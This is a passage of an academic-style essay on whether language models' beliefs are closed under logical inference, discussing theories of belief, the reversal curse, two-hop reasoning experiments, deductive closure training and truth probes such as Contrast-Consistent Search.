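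If a model has neither stored nor derived a conclusion, that explains why it fails to affirm the conclusion better than why it denies it. Such a model should say "I cannot tell" or guess. If it consistently answers "no", there must be a further cause, such as a tendency to reject whatever the user suggests or a stored falsehood such as "Vienna is a seaport".

A representationalist can also say that the model believes the conclusion tacitly, as Harman says people implicitly believe that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a tacit belief as one that a person has never considered but would assent to, and suggests that representationalists explain such beliefs as easily derived from what the person already believes. People usually assent to what they can easily derive, but in the Vienna case the model denies an easily derived conclusion. The model tacitly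 believes that conclusion if easy derivation is enough for tacit belief, but not if assent is also required. Anyone who holds that easy derivation is enough must explain what "easy" means for a language model, since what is easy for a person may not be easy for the model.

### Maps and sets of possibilities

David Armstrong and David Lewis compared beliefs to maps. Someone who draws Austria with land on every side and marks Vienna inside the border has already shown that Vienna is inland. If they move a mountain north on a map, they also change the mountain's distance from the coast and the route from it to an oasis.

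On this view, a model with both premises on one map already has the conclusion. If it answers "no" when asked about the conclusion, the error must come from misreading the map, failing to consult it, or reporting it wrongly. The information should then appear in its answers to other questions, such as which countries a traveller crosses between Vienna and the sea.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study by Gurnee and Tegmark that supports part of this account. Probes recovered the locations of places from the activations of the language model Llama 2, accurately enough that a plot of the results resembled a world map. But coordinates alone do not show whether a place is inland. To infer that Vienna is inland from its position at about 48° north and 16° east, the model also needs the positions of the coasts. If it does not represent the coasts on the same map, it has to take a further step,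 which could fail just as an inference from stored sentences could.

Maps also tend to be more specific than beliefs. A person can believe that there are some lakes east of a mountain without having any view about their number or shape, but it is hard to draw a map that leaves these open. A single map cannot show Vienna as both inland and on the coast, so explaining contradictory beliefs takes at least two maps and an account of when the believer uses each.

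In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker described beliefs by the possibilities they leave open, so the inner states can be sentences, maps or something else. On his account, as on Hintikka's, a model that has both premises about Austria in one such state already believes the conclusion, and it fails to express that belief when it answers "no".

Stalnaker's account makes every believer logically omniscient. It is true in every possible world that 17 × 23 = 391, so even a model that answers 381 counts as believing the right answer. Stalnaker replies that such mistakes come from ignorance about language, because the believer does not realise which truth the sentence expresses. This is a reasonable diagnosis of a model that misreads the phrase "away from the sea", but it works badly for arithmetic. The meanings of "17", "23" and "×" determine which number "17 × 23" refers to. On Stalnaker's account,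 anyone who believes the facts about those meanings must also believe what follows about the whole sentence, so the reply leads back to omniscience.

### Fragments

In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), Lewis recalled believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet Lewis did not believe everything, as he would have if his beliefs were closed under classical logic. He proposed that they belonged to separate fragments, each consistent and each guiding him in different situations. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop the idea that information available for one purpose may be unavailable for another. For example, someone who can immediately spell "dreamt" may struggle to name an English word that ends in "mt".

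Fragmentation contrasts with the "web of belief", in which all beliefs are connected and a change to one can affect any other. A change in one fragment need not affect the rest, and several fragments can contain copies of the same belief. If one fragment contains "Austria has no sea coast" and another contains "Vienna is in Austria", neither has to contain "Vienna has no sea coast", even if each contains everything that follows from its own beliefs.

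A language model could have something like fragments. Chalmers places a model's standing beliefs in its weights, which are fixed in training, and its active judgements in its activations. The weights are the same in every conversation, but the activations also depend on the words of the question. So when a question is about the sea, the information about Austria's borders in the weights might have no effect on the activations.

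But this explanation is too easy to give, because with enough fragments it fits any set of answers in which each answer could be true on its own. A single consistent set of beliefs rules out only one of the eight combinations of answers to the three Vienna questions, and two fragments allow even that one. One fragment can contain "Austria has no sea coast", and the other can contain "Vienna is in Austria" and "Vienna is on the coast". Fragmentation also does not solve the problem of necessary truths if each fragment is a set of possible worlds.

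A fragmentation theorist who posits a new fragment after each failure can explain any failure, so the theorist needs evidence for the fragments besides the failures they are meant to explain. Suppose an evaluator notices that a model puts Vienna on the coast in questions about holidays but not in questions about government. The evaluator could predict that the model will make the same mistake about Graz and Linz in new holiday questions and avoid it in new government questions. If the prediction holds, the evaluator has some reason to think that the model uses separate bodies of information.

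Putting both premises in the prompt is a poor way to choose between the theories, because it should help both a model that failed to combine stored sentences and one that had the information in separate fragments. A more useful test would vary the difficulty of the inference separately from how often the premises appear together in ordinary text. Failures that depend mainly on difficulty would favour the stored-sentence theory. Frequent failures on trivial inferences whose premises rarely appear together would favour the fragment theory. If failures depend mainly on the wording of the conclusion, the model may have the information but fail to express it.

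### Reading beliefs from the mechanism

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to find beliefs, goals and similar attitudes in a system's workings. This requires identifying the whole claim a model represents, not only which concepts are active, because the concepts of Vienna and the sea could both be active whether the model represents Vienna as inland or coastal. It also requires identifying the model's attitude to the claim, because the model might represent that Vienna is on the coast as a belief, a goal, or a supposition for the sake of argument.

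The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, which means recording a system's attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might include the goal of winning, the judgement that a certain queen move will win (with a credence of 0.8), and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, and so has infinitely many beliefs. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements, or searching for attitudes that meet a particular description.

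For the Vienna question, a log of active judgements could show whether the model considered Austria's lack of a coast before answering, but not whether it had a standing belief about Vienna that was never active. Chalmers also proposes reason logging, which would record which attitudes supported later ones and so could show whether the premises contributed to the answer. Existing methods are far from producing such logs. Many probes test for one chosen claim at a time, and methods that don't start from a chosen claim mostly find concepts rather than whole claims. Chalmers expects the programme to take decades.

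### Four standards for a belief-like state

Labeling a state in a log as a belief would also require a reason. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because they think the usual behavioural evidence is weak for language models, though they do not say that every theory of belief requires inner representations. An experimenter can test whether a person prefers a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true, but a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. Smolin and Wilder's later success at predicting choices between hypothetical bets weakens this reason for the most capable models. Researchers can still read and alter the numbers inside a model far more easily than the states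 of a brain.

**Accuracy.** What researchers decode from the internal state should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. We ascribe beliefs to a model partly to explain its success, and a state that was usually wrong about European geography could not explain good answers about it. Accuracy is not enough, because many other properties coincide with truth on a list of settled facts. A probe trained on such a list might instead detect which claims most Westerners believe. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that some probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% on common facts when the test included negated sentences.

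**Coherence.** The beliefs decoded from the state should be consistent, or nearly so. If they come in degrees, they should roughly obey the laws of probability. The decoding method should also work on combinations of claims and give the same result for different wordings of a claim, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the facts. For example, they can check whether the credence that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and the credence that it is odd add up to 1. But coherence is not enough either, since a state that tracked what was true in some imaginary world would also be coherent.

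**Uniformity.** The same decoding method should work across subjects. If a state represented truth one way for cities and the opposite way for numbers, researchers could not use it to discover what the model believed about a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, and they accept that a model could track truth piecemeal, without a single belief-like state. Better methods might also find uniformity where current ones do not.

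The model should use the internal state to produce answers in the way we would expect it to use a belief. Researchers can test this by altering the state to represent a truth as false and checking whether the answers get worse. But a belief does not determine an answer by itself, since accurate beliefs would help a dishonest model deceive the user as well as help an honest one inform them.

For the Vienna test, coherence is the most important of the four. Consistency is usually weaker than closure, but it guarantees closure when every claim gets a verdict, as it does with a simple true-or-false probe. If the probe labels both premises about Austria "true", the only consistent label for "Vienna lies away from the sea" is also "true".

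The model's answers alone are not enough to test whether its underlying state is coherent. A model with a coherent state can still answer inconsistently, for example if it requires unusually high confidence before agreeing that a city lies "away from the sea". Answers can also be made consistent without a coherent underlying state. Kassner and colleagues' solver made Macaw's reported answers more consistent without changing Macaw's weights.

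Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for requiring the state itself to be coherent. Standard theories of rational belief require it, and a measurement should not change when researchers describe the same fact in different words. Coherence also lets researchers say that the model has one view of the world. If a probe found strong belief in "seven is larger than two" but not in "two is smaller than or equal to seven", it would be unclear what the model believed about the numbers.

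This requirement complicates tests of closure, because researchers who choose a state for its coherence cannot then present that coherence as a discovery about the model's beliefs. They can avoid this by choosing the state with one set of entailments and testing it on another. They might still overlook a state that the model uses as a belief but that often fails closure. However, the standards come in degrees, so a state that does well on the other three could count as belief-like despite some failures of coherence.

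### When incoherence is a fault

Incoherent beliefs do not necessarily make a model irrational. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational because standards of rationality do not apply to it.

Hofweber and colleagues first ask whether a model's inner states are beliefs. A state can carry information without being a belief, as animal tracks in snow carry information about local wildlife. Even a state that represents the world may not be a belief. Beliefs are correct only if they are true, so someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not.

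According to Hofweber and colleagues, the internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text are supposed to help it predict its training data. A false picture of the world that did this well would not be defective. Truth can become part of what the states are for if developers reward truthful answers in further training, select the training text for its truth, or connect the model to the world through a camera. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true, which might not connect the model closely enough to the truth.

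If a model aims at truth, there is an argument that its credences should be coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between credences and truth values, which are 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that Vienna is on the coast and 0.6 that it is not. Whether or not Vienna is on the coast, the score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 in both claims would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, which is less inaccurate in either case. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that violate the laws of probability, there are others that are more accurate whatever the truth is.

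To apply this to a language model, Hofweber and colleagues define its credence in p as

credence(p) = probability of assent ÷ (probability of assent + probability of dissent).

If a model asked about Vienna assents with probability 0.6, dissents with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.75. This credence is much easier to measure than a state that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, but it cannot show that a model believes what it denies, because a model that is very likely to dissent has a low credence by definition. Hofweber and colleagues call this credence "revealed belief" and say that the definition does not work for models that can lie.

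Even a model that aims at truth may have learned contradictions from its training text, which contains many. Learning the text accurately would preserve these contradictions, while aiming at truth requires removing them. An inconsistent set of answers does not show which of these two demands produced it. Betz and Richardson's small models suggest that learning faithfully from a mixture of consistent sources can be enough to produce inconsistency. Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on data with a known amount of inconsistency. In a related study, they report that a model's probabilities seemed to track the inconsistency in its data.

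They contrast this with the human case, saying that people learn from a world that contains no contradictions. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because most people who know that Vienna is inland learned it from books, maps or teachers, which also contradict one another about many things. People still have reason to resolve these contradictions because they want to know what the world is like, and so would a model that aims at truth. The excuse is also weak for Vienna, since very little text describes the city as coastal.

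## Whether the model has failed to draw the inference

Suppose a model denies that Vienna lies away from the sea, and it did not copy the denial from its training text. It may not have worked out what its two premises about Austria imply, or it may have done so but answered "no" for another reason, such as a tendency to say "no". We can't tell which from the answer alone.

### Accepting premises and drawing a conclusion

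In Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He does not yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it and still does not accept Z. Achilles then asks for (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the list of premises grows without end.

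The usual lesson is that accepting a rule of inference as another premise is no substitute for applying it. However many premises the Tortoise accepts, he still has to draw the conclusion from them.

An evaluator could repeat Achilles' mistake by asking the model whether Vienna must lie away from the sea if it is in Austria and Austria has no coast. If the model answers yes but keeps denying the conclusion, the evaluator has found a closure failure with three premises instead of two, and still doesn't know whether the model drew the inference. The question is useful anyway, because a "no" would suggest that the model doesn't recognise the entailment or interprets the words differently.

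### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

The question about Vienna and the sea does not mention Austria. To answer immediately from the two premises, a model has to retrieve the fact that Vienna is in Austria and then use Austria to retrieve the fact that Austria has no coast. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Austria the bridge entity.

The order of retrieval matters because a standard network processes a question through its layers once, from first to last, before it produces the first word of the answer. If the model retrieves "Austria" at layer 20, but the facts about Austria's coast are stored around layer 10, it can't look them up in that pass. But if it first writes "Vienna is in Austria", the computation of the next word starts again from the first layer with "Austria" in the text.

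Putting the facts in the prompt avoids the problem. The model does not have to retrieve them from its weights, and attention, the operation by which a network draws on earlier parts of a text, lets it use both at once. A model can therefore reason well from two premises in a prompt but fail to combine the same premises when it has to recall them itself.

### The reversal curse

Even a single stored fact can be hard for a model to use in reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on a small set of texts) on facts about fictitious celebrities. One group of 30 facts put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and another 30 put the name first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order.

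On the description-first facts, the largest GPT-3 model was right 96.7% of the time when a question gave the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when it gave the name and asked for the description. On the name-first facts, it scored 50% when given the name and 0% when given the description. More paraphrases, larger models and a larger dataset made no difference. But when a model such as GPT-4 had "A is B" in its prompt, it easily inferred "B is A".

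Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It correctly named a parent of a celebrity 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent from one of these pairs, it named the child only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. GPT-4 knew, for instance, that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Since the calculation includes only pairs for which GPT-4 had already given the parent, it resembles a closure test with a failure rate of about two thirds. (GPT-4's training may have made it reluctant to discuss private individuals, but Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry.)

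The models probably did not infer the reversed facts and withhold them. Berglund and colleagues accept that this is possible, because a model learns to predict what people would write and might not "tell us" what it had inferred. But when they checked the probabilities, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. If the models had derived the name and something had interfered with the answer, the name should usually have been at least a little more probable than the others. It is also hard to see what in their training would have led them to conceal who composed "Abyssal Melodies".

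Changing the question format changes the results. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained six chat models on the same kind of facts and compared their answers to open and multiple-choice questions.

| Order in training | Given the description, produce the name | Given the description, choose the name from four |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3% to 3.9% | 64.8% to 78.3% |
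| Description first | 84.6% to 94.2% | 22.3% to 31.4% |

Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions. So the models that could not produce a name could often recognise it among the options, but those that could produce it did hardly better than chance.

Lin and colleagues attribute both results to the models' tendency to start from names. When they asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, most of the facts began with a name, even when the training text had always put the description first. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed the symphony, but it began its fact with Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, and named him as the composer.

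They take the success on name-first facts as evidence that the models understand that "A is B" and "B is A" are equivalent, and they attribute the failure to backward recall. But a model given four names could also succeed by recalling each name's description and choosing the name whose description matches the question. It would then need the fact only in the order it learned it, and would be working out the answer when asked rather than drawing on a reversed fact it already held.

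Later research has shown that the reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* found in 2023 that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also describes a modified fine-tuning method that raised Llama's score by about 70 points. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that when a simplified model learns facts in one direction through ordinary training, the weights needed for the other direction stay at zero.

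These remedies do not seem to give a model one fact that it can use in either direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares two training methods that reduce the curse, and its evidence suggests that the models store the two directions as separate entries. That fits the theory that beliefs are like stored sentences better than the theory that they are like maps, since anyone can read a map from the mother to the son as easily as from the son to the mother.

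### Two-hop questions without written reasoning

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without combining two facts if the question's subject and answer appeared together in its training data. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions where this might have happened (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*). For example, a model asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could answer "the United States" because it links her with that country, without working out which country was the host that year.

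Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing 693 sets of facts of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on both facts in each set, in separate documents. For 450 of the sets, the training also included the two-hop question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?) and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. They then tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 sets.

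All four models recalled the single facts and did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out their reasoning. When they didn't write it out, they performed at chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could examine gave the correct city about the same low probability as a city taken from another question. As with the reversal curse, the models showed no sign of having reached the conclusion without expressing it.

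Storing the facts in the wrong order cannot be the whole explanation. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in a usable order by chance, and accuracy should have been near 50%. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama to store the first facts in its earlier layers and the second facts in its later ones, and it still failed to combine them. It did better than chance when the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt.

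Llama also sometimes succeeded when only the first fact was new. For example, it learned that a fictitious person's favourite programming language was Scala, and already knew from its original training who created Scala. It recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so if it had always combined the facts it knew, it would have answered roughly 64% of the two-hop questions correctly. It answered about 20% correctly. Llama can evidently combine two facts without writing anything down, but it did so for less than a third of the questions where it probably knew both.

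Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer a possible explanation for why one familiar fact makes such a difference. They trained small networks from scratch on artificial facts, which they divided into groups A and B. The networks learned every fact singly, but saw two-hop questions built only from group A. Afterwards, the networks could answer new two-hop questions whenever the second fact came from group A, even if the first came from group B. When the second fact came from group B, they stayed near chance however long the training went on.

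By the fifth of its eight layers, the network had correctly identified the bridge entity, but the later layers failed to look up the answer from it. They had learned to do this only for facts in the first group, which had appeared as second steps in the training questions. The second fact here had appeared in training only on its own, where the earlier layers found the answer and the later layers just turned it into a word. When Zhang and colleagues changed the design so that the question passed through the same layers twice, the networks succeeded on every kind of two-hop question.

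If large models work in the same way, this would explain the Scala result, since Llama's original training probably gave it many occasions to use facts about Scala as a second step. It would also mean that a model can complete only the first step of an inference. For example, a model that denies that Vienna is inland may still have got from Vienna to Austria. But the comparison with large models is uncertain, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether they handle each step with a separate circuit, in the order the question requires.

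The figures from 2024 are also a poor guide to what current models can do. In informal trials, GPT-6 Astra has, without writing any reasoning, answered some questions that require combining four or five facts, though it fails on others. An evaluator should not assume that such a model was unable to combine two facts about Austria in one pass. A better approach is to ask it similar questions about less famous towns and see how often it succeeds.

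### Training a model on its own conclusions

Ordinary training makes sentences in the training text more probable, but does not necessarily make their consequences more probable. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this by having a model derive the consequences and then training it on them. The model starts from a statement, writes others that the first one implies or contradicts, and estimates the probability that each is true. A program then finds the most probable way to label the statements true or false that is consistent with the implications and contradictions, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the result.

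Suppose a model gives "Vienna is a seaport" a probability of 0.6 and writes that this implies "Austria has a coast", to which it gives 0.1. The method multiplies the probabilities for each assignment:

- both true: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- both false: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
- only the second true: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04

The remaining assignment, in which only the first statement is true, would score 0.54, but the implication rules it out. The method therefore marks both statements false. This matches Harman's recommendation to give up a premise when its consequence is too implausible.

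Using Llama-2-7B and no outside information, Akyürek and colleagues raised accuracy on a test of factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5%. The share of contradictory pairs in which the model called both statements true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. Most of the improvement did not require the derived consequences, since training only on the starting statements achieved 80.0% and 20.4%.

The reversal results are better evidence. After ordinary fine-tuning on facts about celebrities' parents, the model answered 2.2% of the reversed questions correctly. With Deductive Closure Training, it answered 48.3%, although its score in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. On two other sets of reversed facts, it reached only 10.7% and 15.7%. (The researchers also used the method to spread the effects of edited facts.)

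The model was trained on consequences it had written itself, so it could already draw many of these inferences when the starting fact was in its prompt. Its earlier failures came largely from not having drawn them. The training added particular conclusions to the weights, each one step away from a starting fact, but did not make the model infer more in general. An evaluator who tested only those conclusions would overestimate how many of the consequences of its beliefs the model affirms.

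### Separating missing knowledge from failed inference

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tried to separate missing knowledge from failed reasoning by pairing each reasoning question with checks on the knowledge it needs. In one question, a patient with severe kidney disease takes a high dose of the diabetes drug metformin. The model must decide whether this description entails, contradicts or leaves open the claim that the treatment should control blood sugar, reduce cardiovascular risk and protect the kidneys. According to the answer key, the description contradicts the claim. For the knowledge checks, the model must mark statements true or false, including one that the dose is unsafe because of the patient's kidneys and another that it is safe.

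Six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 91.8% on the checks. Jullien and colleagues report an average of 25% on the reasoning questions, though the scores they give for the separate tasks average about 21%. On questions like the metformin one, the models scored about 4%. On average, 87% of the models' repeated answers agreed. Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the medical knowledge but cannot combine it.

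The low scores are suspicious, though. Guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so a model at 4% must have been systematically choosing a different label. That label may have been defensible, because a dangerous dose of metformin can still lower blood sugar, so the danger does not strictly contradict the whole statement. In another task, the model reads that 40% of wounds healed after treatment, with no comparison group, and must judge whether the treatment speeds healing. The paper's discussion treats "left open" as the correct answer, but its template labels such statements contradictions. If the scoring followed the template, it marked correct answers wrong. Each task also had only ten questions.

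Written reasoning made little difference either. GPT-4o averaged 15% with or without it. If its difficulty had been combining stored facts in a single pass, as in the two-hop experiments, writing out the steps should have helped.

Some individual answers are more informative than the averages. In one question, a patient has the symptoms of a urinary tract infection and a positive urine culture, but her doctor suggests a pulled muscle. In one response, the model wrote that an infection seemed reasonable on the objective evidence, but labelled the claim a contradiction because the doctor disagreed. A model can thus derive a consequence without affirming it, and we can see this only in its written reasoning.

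The paired design would work well for Vienna if the checks were kept simple. "Vienna is in Austria" and "Austria has no coast" test the premises. "Vienna cannot be on the coast, because Austria has none" states the whole argument. Like many of the medical checks, it tests whether the model can recognise an inference, which is easier than drawing one unprompted.

### Whether written reasoning reveals a belief or creates one

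In ECF-Bench, writing out the reasoning reduced closure failures but did not eliminate them. Suppose a model answering at once denies that Vienna lies away from the sea, but affirms it after writing down both premises. The writing may have revealed a belief the model already had, or it may have created one, as Joe forms a belief about 156 eggs by multiplying. In Audi's terms, the model had a dispositional belief before writing in the first case, and only a disposition to believe in the second.

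The invented facts about Russ and Hay are the clearest examples of creation, because the models' probabilities showed no trace of the answer before they wrote anything. With Vienna, either description could be right. The written text may also have little to do with the answer. Balesni and colleagues note earlier research showing that a chain of thought does not always reflect the process that produces a model's answer. An evaluator can check by changing "Austria" to "Croatia" in the written reasoning and letting the model continue. If the answer changes to match, the model is working it out from the text; otherwise, the answer probably has some other source.

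A third condition helps to locate the failure. The evaluator restates the premises in the prompt but still requires an immediate answer.

| Immediate answer | Premises restated, immediate answer | Written reasoning | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies | Affirms | Affirms | The model can draw the inference but did not bring the stored premises together |
| Denies | Denies | Affirms | The step is too hard for the model without writing |
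| Denies | Affirms | Denies | The model does not recall the right premises even when it writes |
| Denies | Denies | Denies | The wording, a stored falsehood or a general inability to draw the inference |

Restating only "Vienna is in Austria" would narrow down the first case. If that alone changes the answer, the model had failed to infer Austria from Vienna.

The theories of belief interpret these patterns differently. If beliefs are stored sentences, a model in the first row had stored both premises but not the conclusion, so the writing created its belief in the conclusion, unless a model tacitly believes whatever it can easily derive. A fragmentation theorist would say that the premises were in separate fragments until the prompt or the writing put them together. Llama's ability to combine new facts that had appeared in the same document is evidence for this view.

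On the map and possible-worlds views, writing only helps the model express a belief it already had, as long as both premises were in one state. The most important comparison for these views is between different immediate answers. If the model answers "no" about Vienna and the sea, but its immediate advice to a boat owner from Vienna is to go abroad to find a coast, the information was there before any written reasoning. The case of Russ and Hay is awkward for these views, because anyone who holds them must say either that the models already had a belief about where Russ's spouse was born, although nothing in their immediate answers reflected it, or that the two facts were in separate states.

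For a dispositionalist, a model that affirms the conclusion only after reasoning has part of the belief. An interpretationist would ask whether ascribing the belief predicts what the model does when it can't write out its reasoning first. Neither has to say when the belief began, but both can ask how long it lasts. Joe will probably remember his 156 eggs tomorrow. A model's weights do not change when it reasons, so in a new conversation, with no record of the old one, it will be as likely to deny that Vienna is inland as it was before. If the believer is the thread, the reasoning may have given it a new belief, but the trained model retains nothing from that reasoning unless someone trains it on the conclusion.

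## Whether activations hold what the answers leave out

A model that answers "no" when asked whether Vienna is inland may still encode the correct answer at some point before it responds. The studies by Berglund and colleagues and by Balesni and colleagues found no sign of unexpressed conclusions, but they looked only at the probabilities that models gave to possible answers, which come from the end of the computation. To find out whether a model encodes a claim that it does not affirm, researchers have to examine its activations in earlier layers.

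Representationalists expect cases in which a model's activations hold information that its answers leave out. A dispositionalist would say that the model lacks the belief if it never uses that information in what it says or does. But both need to know whether the activations hold the information.

### Training a truth probe

The usual tool is a probe. To train one to detect truth, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Peru". They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token, because only that position has received information from the whole statement. This gives a list of several thousand numbers, h, for each statement, which is the probe's only input. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to using a brain scan to work out whether someone believes the claim they are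 thinking about.

A linear probe, which is the simplest kind, multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p(true) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A total of 2 gives p = 0.88, and a total of −2 gives p = 0.12. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b, but not the language model, until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, so researchers often say they have found a "truth direction".

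The researchers then test the probe on statements it did not see in training, preferably about a different subject. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this with six subjects, training on five and testing on the sixth, and their probes did well. Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, rebuilt the probes for another model, LLaMA 30B, and added negated test sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to around 50%, and five of the six probes did worse than chance. The probes still did poorly when the training statements included the positive version of every negated test sentence, along with 550 negated statements about companies.

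A probe that ignored the word "not" would have got nearly every negated sentence wrong. Scores near 50% suggest that the probes had learned a more complicated property that coincided with truth in the original statements. A probe that can't handle negation can't show whether the model encodes a claim with a hidden negation, such as "Vienna lies away from the sea".

Levinstein and Herrmann also warn against treating a probe's output as the model's credence. Training penalises only the probe for inaccurate numbers. An output of 0.9 may therefore reflect the probe's confidence, given the information it can extract, even if the model itself represents the claim as certain or as doubtful.

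### Contrast-Consistent Search

Another drawback of training on labels is that people can label only what they already know. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use logic instead of labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives a claim and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. CCS is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much a consistency requirement can help identify a model's beliefs.

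The method turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Is Vienna on a sea coast? Yes" and "Is Vienna on a sea coast? No". The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To reduce its influence, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. They then trained a linear probe to minimise

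loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²,

averaged over all the questions. Here p(yes) is the probability that the probe gives to the "Yes" text, and p(no) is the probability that it gives to the "No" text. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises probes that do not commit themselves.

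| p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although Vienna is on the coast according to one and not according to the other. CCS sorts the texts into two groups but does not determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so the method could not score below 50%. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the true group, presumably because "p and q" is true less often than p alone.

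Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for any lean towards one label, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. (These averages leave out a sixth model, T0, because it had trained on most of the datasets.) When the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8% on the same model. Its activations seemed to keep the right answers while its outputs got worse. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models, however, so this evidence comes from a single model.

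Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30B with simple statements and their negations. The loss was almost zero, between 0.002 and 0.004, which means the directions CCS found were almost perfectly consistent. But they had very little to do with truth, since the linear probes were only 53% to 56% accurate.

### Consistent features other than truth

A probe can reach zero loss by tracking only whether a question contains an even number of letters. Suppose it assigns probability 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the number is even, and does the reverse when it is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the same construction works for any yes-or-no property of a question.

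The proof shows that these probes exist, but a linear probe might be unable to express them, or training might never find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to train a probe that was supposed to detect whether each review was positive. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text, the probe's accuracy at detecting positive reviews fell to chance, and in many runs it sorted the texts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, they included in each prompt a randomly chosen opinion, from an expert called Alice, that the review was positive or negative. The probe then detected Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

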